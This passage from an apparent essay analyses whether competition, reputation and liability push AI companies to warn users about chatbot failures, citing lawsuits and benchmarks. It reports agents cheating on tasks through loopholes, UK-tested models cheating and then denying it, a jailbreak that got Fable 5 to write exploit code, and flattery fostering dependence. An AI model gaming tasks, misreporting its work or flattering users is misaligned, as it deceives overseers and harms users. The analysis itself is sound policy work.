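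Grossman suggested warranties against breakdown as another solution for products whose quality is hard to check. Buyers can treat anything less than full cover as a sign of a poor product. This works for a car because the owner knows when it has broken down. But a chatbot user often can't tell that an answer is false, and the chance of a false answer depends on the question as well as the model. Anthropic and Microsoft both put the risk on the user in their terms. When rivals' terms are much the same, buyers can't use them to work out which product is worse.

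Competition can still help consumers who never read test results. Companies often sell businesses the same models that run their consumer apps, so if banks and law firms insist on fewer hallucinations, consumers get a better chatbot too. The Los Angeles restaurant hygiene cards also led restaurants to clean up, which helped diners more than a warning about a dirty kitchen would have. But business customers press only for what they need, and a bank has little reason to ask whether a model will encourage someone's delusions over weeks of conversation.

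### Published rates and outside rankings

AI companies voluntarily publish failure rates, especially when the rates are falling. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's prompt-injection rate and gpt-5-thinking's rate of major false claims next to much higher rates for older models. Each comparison gives customers a reason to move to the newer model. Competition produces only limited disclosure here, because the higher rates belong to models the company has already improved on. Unraveling would require companies to publish poor results when they have nothing better to offer.

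Outside testers can report a model's failures without waiting for the company to disclose them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, contains reports on 78 models and results from 17 tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the work. It covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, meaning their agents cheated least. The table combines figures from the tracker and the news report.

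| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A ranking like this shows a company's result whether or not the company would have published it, and it measures every company the same way, as the hygiene grades did. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of models' training data. This makes the results harder to game, but readers have to trust Gray Swan. The firm has a policy on its independence, which matters because OpenAI used Gray Swan's attacks to test GPT-6 Astra.

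Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Companies whose models are harder to break can advertise differences that large.

Other tests give companies less to boast about. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The denials also suggest that users may not learn about a model's faults by asking it.

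Few ordinary users are likely to see these figures. InternetUA describes the tracker as helping developers set common standards and businesses judge the risks of particular models. Within a week, Cawley (2026) had also covered it in the Pro section of the technology site TechRadar, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A consumer who saw the ranking might struggle to use it, because Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% and knowing that an app is called Gemini isn't enough to identify which figure applies.

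Los Angeles put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, where people decide whether to go in. The notices recorded under chatbots' text boxes give no grade. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, argues that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For chatbots, that might mean a fixed place in the app for a standard failure rate, so that users would notice if it were blank. The tracker is too new to show whether a poor ranking drives customers away from a company or changes what the company tells them.

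### Candor as a selling point

Grossman deliberately made the problem hard by assuming the seller would never deal with the buyer again. AI companies are in a better position because they sell subscriptions and want repeat customers. A company that admits one fault may be easier to believe when it claims to have fixed another.

After the flattery episode in 2025, OpenAI promised to explain known limitations with future updates, which fits this reasoning. Anthropic's frankness with investors is weaker evidence that the company chooses to be candid, because the law required it to describe its risks.

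A company benefits most from a reputation for candor when users would have discovered the fault anyway. GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that OpenAI would have looked evasive if it had said nothing. If a chatbot misstates an obscure tax rule, its maker may never be embarrassed, because most of the people it misleads won't know. The company loses the least by not warning these users, although they need a warning most.

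## The case that competition keeps companies quiet

Unraveling depends on customers being suspicious when a company doesn't disclose something, and many customers never think about what a company has left out. A rival could tell them and win their business, but *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why the rival may gain nothing by doing so. The paper studies shrouding, in which a seller hides a drawback of its product from buyers because hiding it is profitable.

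### Hilton and Transparent

Suppose a room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests compare hotels by room price, then spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which in this example cost the hotel nothing. Hilton needs $100 per guest to break even, so competition pushes its advertised price down to $80. A rival chain called Transparent gives its extras away, charges $100 for the room and warns everybody about Hilton's extra charges.

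The warning teaches guests to bring a cell phone and take a taxi. Avoiding the extras this way costs them about $10 in inconvenience.

| Guest | Full cost at Hilton | Full cost at Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't think about extras | $80 + $20 = $100 | $100 |
| Knows about extras and avoids them | $80 + $10 = $90 | $100 |

Transparent's campaign has made Hilton a better deal for the people who heard it, so none of them switch. No hotel makes money by educating customers, even though the customers benefit. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

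The result depends on how many guests are unaware. If their share is α, Hilton earns an average of $20α per guest from extras and charges $100 − $20α for the room. An aware guest then pays $110 − $20α in all, which beats Transparent's $100 only if α is more than half. In general, shrouding survives when

α > e / p̄

where e is what it costs a customer to avoid the extra and p̄ is the most the seller can charge for it. If only 40% of guests were unaware, Hilton's room would cost $92, an aware guest would pay $102 in all, and Transparent would win that guest's business.

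Adding competitors doesn't change this, and neither does making advertising free. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. On Hewlett-Packard's website, finding that cost took more clicks from a printer's home page than finding any other information about the printer.

### Where chatbots differ from hotels

Some of this applies to chatbots. People choose a chatbot for its price, speed and fluency, and a careful user can catch many false answers by checking them. A company that taught the public where chatbots go wrong might therefore make ChatGPT users more careful without gaining many new customers.

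But Hilton collects the $20, whereas an AI company earns nothing when its chatbot misstates a tax rule. Suppose Hilton's hidden drawback were thin walls, which made the room worth $20 less to each guest and earned the hotel nothing. Hilton would then have to charge $100 for the room. A guest who learned about the walls and spent $10 on earplugs would pay $110, and would be better off in a quiet room at Transparent for $100. So a company with a more reliable chatbot does have a reason to educate its rivals' customers.

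The hotel comparison applies better to flattery, if flattery keeps people talking and the company earns more when they do. But if users pay a flat subscription, longer conversations cost the company money.

If every hotel has thin walls, Transparent has nothing better to offer, and two other points in Gabaix and Laibson's paper matter more than the hotel example. First, some educated customers leave the market altogether, as someone might after learning that a $50 printer costs at least ten times that to run. Second, Gabaix and Laibson assume in their model that customers who learn about a drawback at one firm watch for it at every firm, but customers may think of it only at the firm that told them. Someone who reads in ChatGPT that it often gets refund rules wrong may try Gemini, see no such notice and conclude that Gemini gets them right.

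This is a better argument for silence than the curse of debiasing because it doesn't depend on hidden revenue. It requires only that rivals' products have similar faults and that customers treat a warning as information about one product rather than all of them.

Gabaix and Laibson expect the shrouding of any particular extra to wear off as customers learn about it, and independent reviewers to speed this up. But they also expect sellers to keep inventing new extras. An AI company's customers can have more to learn even without a new extra, because an update can change which questions a chatbot gets wrong.

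### One company's decision

Consider a company that earns a margin of $10 per user, after the cost of serving them. It knows that its chatbot often misstates tax rules and is thinking of telling users so. (All the numbers are invented.) For every 100 users, the warning drives 8 to a rival whose chatbot is just as bad at tax, a loss of $80. It also prevents half a harmful failure, or one for every 200 users. Warning pays only if

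0.5 × (cost to the company of one failure) > $80

so one failure has to cost the company more than $160.

A wrong answer can cost the company refunds, complaints, canceled subscriptions and damages, but the company doesn't bear the user's own loss unless the user can make it pay. Say a wrong answer costs the user $1,000 and the company $100. For every 100 users, a warning would save the users $500 and the company $50, but 8 users would leave, costing the company $80 in lost margin. The company is therefore $30 better off saying nothing. The 8 who leave would be no safer, because their new chatbot makes the same mistakes without a warning.

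The next table changes one fact at a time.

| Situation | Margin lost per 100 users | Failures prevented per 100 users | Break-even cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $80 | 0.5 | $160 |
| Rivals post the same warning, so only 2 users leave | $20 | 0.5 | $40 |
| The warning appears only with tax questions, and 1 user leaves | $10 | 0.5 | $20 |
| The $10 is monthly, and the 8 would have stayed a year | $960 | 0.5 | $1,920 |
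| The warning is vague and prevents a tenth as many failures | $80 | 0.05 | $1,600 |
| The failure harms one user in a million, and the warning prevents half of these cases | $80 | 0.00005 | $1.6 million |

Making the warning smaller leaves the break-even point at $160, because if half as many people notice it, 4 leave and it prevents a quarter of a failure. The deciding factor is the number of people who leave for each failure prevented, which is much lower for a notice shown at the moment of risk than for one that everybody sees all the time.

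A company could show a warning to some users and compare them with the rest to measure how many leave because of it. The cost of a failure is harder to estimate and depends partly on courts and regulators.

### What deters a warning about each failure

Warning users about hallucinations makes it harder to sell an assistant as dependable, especially in the fields where companies want to grow. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can analyze users' medical records and data from their wearable devices. The Washington Times (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic say their chatbots are no substitute for professional care. Such a general statement does little to hurt their sales, since it would be true of any chatbot. A warning that the product misreads one blood test in fifty (an invented figure) would be far more useful to patients but far harder to include in an advertisement.

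A detailed warning about a jailbreak may attract regulators and reach people who want to exploit the flaw. Security researchers have long argued over when to publish such flaws. The warning also does little for ordinary users, who are seldom the victims of a jailbreak and can't prevent one, though parents might want to know how easily a teenager could get past the safeguards. Prompt injection is different because the user is the victim, and a company can suggest precautions without telling attackers anything new.

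A warning about persona instability interferes with the relationship that brings some users back. If a woman has talked to a chatbot about her divorce every night for a month, and then reads that it tends to agree with people more as a conversation goes on, she may reasonably wonder whether it was right to take her side. This argument is based on incentives, and there is little direct evidence about how users would react. But users responded well to the flattering GPT-4o when OpenAI tested it before release, which suggests that people don't mind flattery until it becomes obvious.

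### The June 2026 jailbreak dispute

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

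The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone.

A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability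 normal for any model built to write secure code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

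Anthropic therefore lost its best public model for almost three weeks, and its planned share sale was in doubt. After the controls ended, the forecasting firm FutureSearch moved its worst-case date for the sale from April 2028 to 2027 and raised its pessimistic estimate of the company's value from about $627 billion to $720 billion. Both revised estimates were still far too pessimistic. Anthropic went public on November 19 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported.

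Sales also recovered, or never fell much. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considers that growth slow by Anthropic's standards, but attributes the slowness mainly to stronger competition and customers' complaints about the models.

A product came off the market within three days of its release because of one specific finding, and a company could take this as a reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks. But Amazon's researchers made that finding, and silence from Anthropic would not have stopped them.

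Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells competing models. Roytburg says Amazon may have been genuinely worried by what it had found, but quotes an analyst who expects Amazon to view Anthropic as an enemy in many cases. Either way, the case shows a limit of the shrouding model, because a company that gains nothing by educating a rival's customers may still gain by telling a government that can shut down the rival's product.

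General candor didn't help Anthropic much. It said at launch that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and the controls came anyway. Its new promises are mostly about what it will tell the government. Fable's users get a notice when the filter blocks a request, but Anthropic did not promise them reports of significant jailbreaks.

### The missing medical disclaimers

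Sharma and colleagues found that about a quarter of AI models' health answers in 2022 included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor, compared with under 1% in 2025. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted by O'Donnell, suspects that companies are dropping the disclaimer to compete for users. He argues that without it, people worry less about false medical advice and use the chatbot more. His research found that people generally trust AI too much on health questions.

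Competition is a plausible explanation for companies' silence, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Companies under the same pressure have behaved very differently from one another. In the count of models' mental-health answers, published in November 2026, one model routinely included disclaimers while many others almost never did.

Better accuracy may explain part of the decline in disclaimers over the years, but it doesn't explain which answers still carry them. If models dropped disclaimers because they had become accurate enough not to need them, disclaimers should have lasted longest where the models are least reliable, and the little evidence available suggests otherwise. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented cases, found almost no linear relationship between how often DeepSeek R1's answers were potentially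 harmful and how often they carried a disclaimer. In the back-pain study, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a disclaimer with every written answer but with none of its answers about images, even though reading a scan is no safer. That study had only five image questions.

A third possible explanation is that users found the disclaimers annoying. People in the survey by Kelley and colleagues disliked general warnings, and few would want to read the same disclaimer after every question about a sore throat. Companies also train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so disclaimers could have faded because raters marked them down, without anybody deciding to remove them. The models still advised users to see a doctor, which is more useful than a disclaimer.

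It is hard to tell whether a company removed a disclaimer to avoid annoying users or to increase use, because companies remove annoyances to keep their users. What replaces the disclaimer is better evidence of the motive. A company that only wanted to spare users the repetition could show a specific notice where its model is weak, such as on scans.

Companies have said little about their reasons. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on chatbots' answers to medical questions, OpenAI and Google declined to comment. Anthropic said it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask such questions, but in the November count, Claude Fable 5 almost never told people asking about their own mental health that it was not a doctor or was not qualified.

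### What a public failure costs

The best reply to all this is that one public failure can cost a company more than years of warnings. If the invented company has 10 million users and a margin of $10 per user per year, the warning loses it $8 million a year. A $400 million scandal would cost as much as fifty years of warnings. The company can't be sure that a warning would prevent a scandal, but the warning saves money on average if it lowers the chance of one by more than two percentage points a year.

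Companies take this danger seriously. Ortutay reports that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm." When OpenAI and Anthropic announced plans for health care in January 2026, Google did not join them. Olson (2026) suggests in a Bloomberg opinion column, *ChatGPT's AI Health-Care Push Has a Fatal Flaw*, that Google may have known from experience how badly such an effort can go. If that is right, fear of another failure led Google to hold back a product. Holding it back protects people but does not inform them about the products already on sale.

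Being candid also protects a company only partly. Anthropic lists a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI among the risks to its own business, and warning Claude's users would not prevent an incident at a rival. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so the largest harms deter it less than their size would suggest. Nolan notes a related warning in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

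The reply that the threat of scandal pushes companies to warn users works best for failures that make the news, such as a chatbot that encourages a delusion or an agent that empties a bank account. A $1,000 loss from a wrong answer about tax does not make the news, so the company has little reason to warn users about such errors unless they can recover some of the money from it.

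## The case that liability decides

On the third view, companies warn users when they would lose more in damages by staying silent than in sales by warning them. A lawsuit can shift a user's loss onto the company. In the tax example, a wrong answer cost the user $1,000 and the company $100, and warning users was profitable only if each failure cost the company more than $160. If just over 6% of the people harmed recovered their $1,000 from the company, its average cost per failure would exceed $160.

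Much then depends on which warnings courts accept, because a company will give only the minimum warning it needs to protect itself. If judges accept "ChatGPT can make mistakes", OpenAI has no legal reason to name the questions ChatGPT gets wrong.

### What an injured user has to prove

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the rules vary. Many courts draw on section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. A missing warning makes a product defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it.

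Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she can drink grapefruit juice with her heart medicine, and she ends up in the hospital. To win a failure-to-warn claim, she has to show that the company knew or should have known about errors of this kind. Courts hold a maker to what reasonable testing would have revealed, so a company can't avoid liability just by not testing. But she still has to persuade the court that a reasonable company would have run a test that would have revealed such errors.

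The company may reply that the danger was obvious. Nobody has to warn people that a knife cuts, and most of the Americans Kelley and colleagues surveyed already knew that generative AI makes mistakes. The user could answer that she knew chatbots made mistakes, but not that this one invented reassuring facts about medicines. The more broadly a court describes the risk, the more obvious it seems and the less the company has to disclose.

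If the company did post a notice, the court asks whether it was adequate. That depends on its content, clarity and prominence, and on who was likely to read it. A small line under a text box might be enough for a mistake about a film's release date but not for one about a heart medicine.

She also has to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Courts in some states presume that people follow adequate warnings, so the company must prove that she would have ignored one. Elsewhere she must prove that she would have put down the juice. Evidence that people skip warnings helps the company at this stage.

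A company can be liable for a design it could reasonably have made safer, even if it gave users a good warning. For example, if the company could cheaply have had its chatbot look up drug interactions in a reliable database, telling users to check for themselves may not be enough. Liability can therefore lead a company to fix its chatbot without telling users anything.

### Two rulings on notices

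OpenAI's general warnings helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. In 2023, Fred Riehl, who edited a news site about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the group had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The lawsuit did not involve Walters. Riehl had a link to the lawsuit, soon found that ChatGPT's answer was false and never published it.

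In May 2025, the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since OpenAI had warned users about inaccurate output and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link. The judge also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault, and counted the company's warnings among the reasonable steps it had taken. Walters had argued, in effect, that releasing a system known to make things up was careless in itself. The judge rejected that standard and found that Walters had suffered no damages.

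The ruling is encouraging for a company that relies on a footer, but it comes from one trial court, and OpenAI would have won on the lack of damages alone. A defamation case also depends on what the reader believed, while a court in a product case would ask whether the notice could have kept somebody safe.

A Canadian tribunal was less forgiving in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot answered that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have read it. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of Air Canada's website was accurate and another was not. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages,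 plus interest and fees.

The small-claims tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada didn't rule on a footer like ChatGPT's, and its decision doesn't bind other courts. But its reasoning counts against relying on a notice that only tells people to check. A notice stating that the chatbot often got bereavement fares wrong would have given Moffatt a reason to open the link.

Unlike the other defendant, Air Canada was answering its own customer about its own fares, so it owed that customer reasonable care and could easily have found the right answer. A travel company that puts another firm's model on its website may therefore face more legal risk from a wrong answer about refunds than the firm that built the model.

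### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability covers only products, and courts have often declined to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, became severely ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them or to warn readers that it hadn't. However, the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might be a product too.

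Hallucination is hard to bring under product law because a chatbot's false answer looks rather like a false page in an encyclopedia. Product liability also generally covers injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss. The user who lost $1,000 to a wrong answer about tax would need another kind of claim, such as the careless misstatement that Moffatt proved.

Plaintiffs have done better by attacking the chatbot's design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including failure to warn. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product for these claims because they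 concerned specific design features. The judge let the company argue that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output as speech, but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech.

The court made this ruling before anyone had proved the facts, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The case settled before the court reached the merits, so no judge or jury decided what warning the company should have given, and other companies can't learn from the case what warning would have been adequate.

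### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest test is now in California. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI on February 3 as JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the move, while the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, opposed it. By December 1, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, from the same date, treats OpenAI's responsibility as an open question. A related federal case over a murder and suicide is also proceeding after a judge refused to pause it in April (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

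The plaintiffs' main allegations concern persona instability and emotional dependence rather than false facts. In their request for coordination, seven of them alleged that OpenAI had failed to warn consumers about ChatGPT's risks. They said its flattery, human-like manner, memory for intimate details and constant availability fostered a harmful dependence. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, a young man who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI knew ChatGPT's human-like design hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes failure-to-warn claims under both strict product liability and negligence.

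A warning that addressed these claims could say that ChatGPT may agree with you more than it should, especially in a long conversation, and that it cannot replace a person who knows you. This would be far more specific than "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The plaintiffs would still have to show that such a warning could have changed what happened to somebody already in distress. In the Raines' case, it might also have reached the parents.

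OpenAI has raised most of the available defenses. The National Law Review reports that in the coordinated cases it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", which would take it outside strict product liability. In its November 2025 response to the Raines, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. It also pointed to notices telling people to check answers before relying on them. If a court accepts those notices as adequate, every AI company will have reason to keep its own notices general.

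In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Such a warning is hard to fit into an ordinary duty to warn users, because the people in danger weren't using the chatbot.

Users have also sued over false answers, though these suits are harder to win under product law. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In another suit, a business owner alleges that after ChatGPT gave her faulty legal guidance, she asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth, and it supplied an electronic signature and called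 it binding (Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*). She claims that OpenAI knew or should have known that paying users would rely on such answers.

Liability is a much stronger incentive to warn users in the death cases than in the tax example, where few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000. When a failure harmed one user in a million, a warning had to save the hypothetical company $1.6 million per failure to pay for itself. A single wrongful-death verdict can exceed that amount.

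### State suits for deception

States can sue over small losses that no single user would pursue. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's advertisements present ChatGPT as reliable help with health care, car repairs and a 2,000-acre farm, without disclosing that it can be wrong. The complaint also lists failure to warn of ChatGPT's dangers as an unfair, unconscionable, deceptive and negligent act.

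The deception claim avoids two of the obstacles that users face. Florida's law covers services as well as goods, so it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT is a product. An omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment, which is easier to show than it is to show that a warning would have saved a particular person. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each violation if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, though the court could count violations differently or set a far lower penalty.

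On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. Bernard and Hendrix, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), add that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that the alleged harms include poor tax advice. Courts in nine states therefore have similar claims before them, and they may disagree about what OpenAI had to disclose.

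*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and by saying that "no system can be perfect". It also reports that states won $942 million from Meta with the same legal approach, so OpenAI can't dismiss the threat.

Courts will have to decide whether the seven-word notice in the app makes up for what the advertisements leave out. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by the privacy group EPIC. OpenAI could obey such an order by dropping safety claims from its advertisements, without telling users about any of ChatGPT's failures.

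### Published admissions as evidence

The Florida Attorney General quotes OpenAI's own publications to show that the company knew of the dangers. One is the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI wrote that the model might respond to unsafe input by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida concludes that OpenAI has known for years that its product advises people on how best to commit dangerous acts. The quotation is fair evidence that OpenAI knew of the fault, but it describes a problem that remained after one stage of training, and OpenAI went on to explain the further training it used to reduce that problem.

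Florida stretches a second admission further. In its first post about the flattery episode, on April 29, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida applies this to GPT-4o as used by five named people, including Adam Raine. But OpenAI was explaining an update that it finished rolling out on April 25, and Raine had died on April 11. The sentence doesn't prove that GPT-4o flattered users before the update, though other evidence may.

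Other plaintiffs do the same. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes the flattery post as something OpenAI "later admitted". Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders rather than damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites as evidence executives' public estimates of catastrophe and Anthropic's amended prospectus. Anthropic had warned investors weeks earlier that this might happen.

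These suits do give a company a reason to publish less. Plaintiffs usually have to persuade a judge that their claim is plausible before they can demand internal documents, and a system card gives them evidence they can use at that stage. After that, withholding information protects the company less, because its test results and emails may come out anyway. Florida also relies on former OpenAI employees, one of whom said that the company planned a launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

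OpenAI wrote the GPT-4 admission for researchers, so Florida can argue that it told experts what it didn't tell users. If OpenAI had shown users a similar sentence, it could have cited that sentence in its defense, as it cited its general warnings in *Walters*. A company can give both audiences the same information by telling users more or by telling researchers less. Liability alone doesn't determine which it will choose, but business customers who want failure rates give it a reason not to tell researchers less.

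Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove that a product was defective or needed a warning, so a company can add a notice without conceding that it should have been there before. California's rule is narrower. The state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, which matters for the San Francisco cases. Neither rule generally protects a public explanation of what went wrong, so adding a warning to the app is legally safer than publishing a frank account of why users needed it, although the account may teach the public more.

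### What companies owe investors

Differences in what investors and users can sue for help explain the gap between the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus and those in its chat window. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly offered shares can sue if the prospectus leaves out an important fact that the law required, or one needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. These investors have a much easier case than a user hurt by a chatbot.

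| Question | User suing over a missing warning | Investor suing under section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company have known of the problem? | It must have known or should have known | No |
| Must the claimant show that better information would have changed what they did? | Yes, though some states presume it | Generally no |
| What is the loss? | The injury, which the missing warning must have caused | The fall in the shares' value, unless the company proves another cause |

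If investors pay $100 for a share that is worth $70 when they sue, they may recover $30 a share, even if they never read the prospectus. In a large share sale, leaving one paragraph out of the prospectus could cost the company billions. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have their own reasons to insist on disclosure.

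Courts also expect warnings to investors to be specific. A detailed warning about a risk can protect a company when a forecast goes wrong, but standard wording that would suit any company generally can't. A company can mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on that basis over a security flaw. This helps explain why Anthropic admits in its prospectus that people have already got around its safeguards.

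Investors' lawsuits therefore produce the kind of disclosure that users rarely get. But these lawsuits protect the value of shares, so a danger to users belongs in a prospectus only if it could hurt the business. A detailed prospectus also does little to reduce sales, because few people read one before using a chatbot.

### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) explain how a reform that made companies tell users everything they know about their products could leave everyone knowing less. A company that must publish bad results may prefer not to look for them.

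Suppose a company doesn't know whether its chatbot is safe for medical questions, and there is an even chance that it is. In this invented example, customers would pay $100 for a chatbot they knew to be safe, $60 for one they knew to be risky and $80 for one that nobody had tested. Testing costs $5 per customer. Assume that if the company is allowed to hide a bad result, customers take its silence to mean it hasn't tested.

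| Rule | Price after a good result | Price after a bad result | Average after paying for the test | Price without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company must publish every result | $100 | $60 | $75 | $80 |
| The company may keep quiet | $100 | $80 | $85 | $80 |

If the company must publish its test results, it loses $5 by testing, so it doesn't test. If it may keep the results private, it gains $5 by testing, and customers at least learn about the good results. If customers grew suspicious of companies that published no results, they would pay less for untested chatbots too, which would make testing even more attractive.

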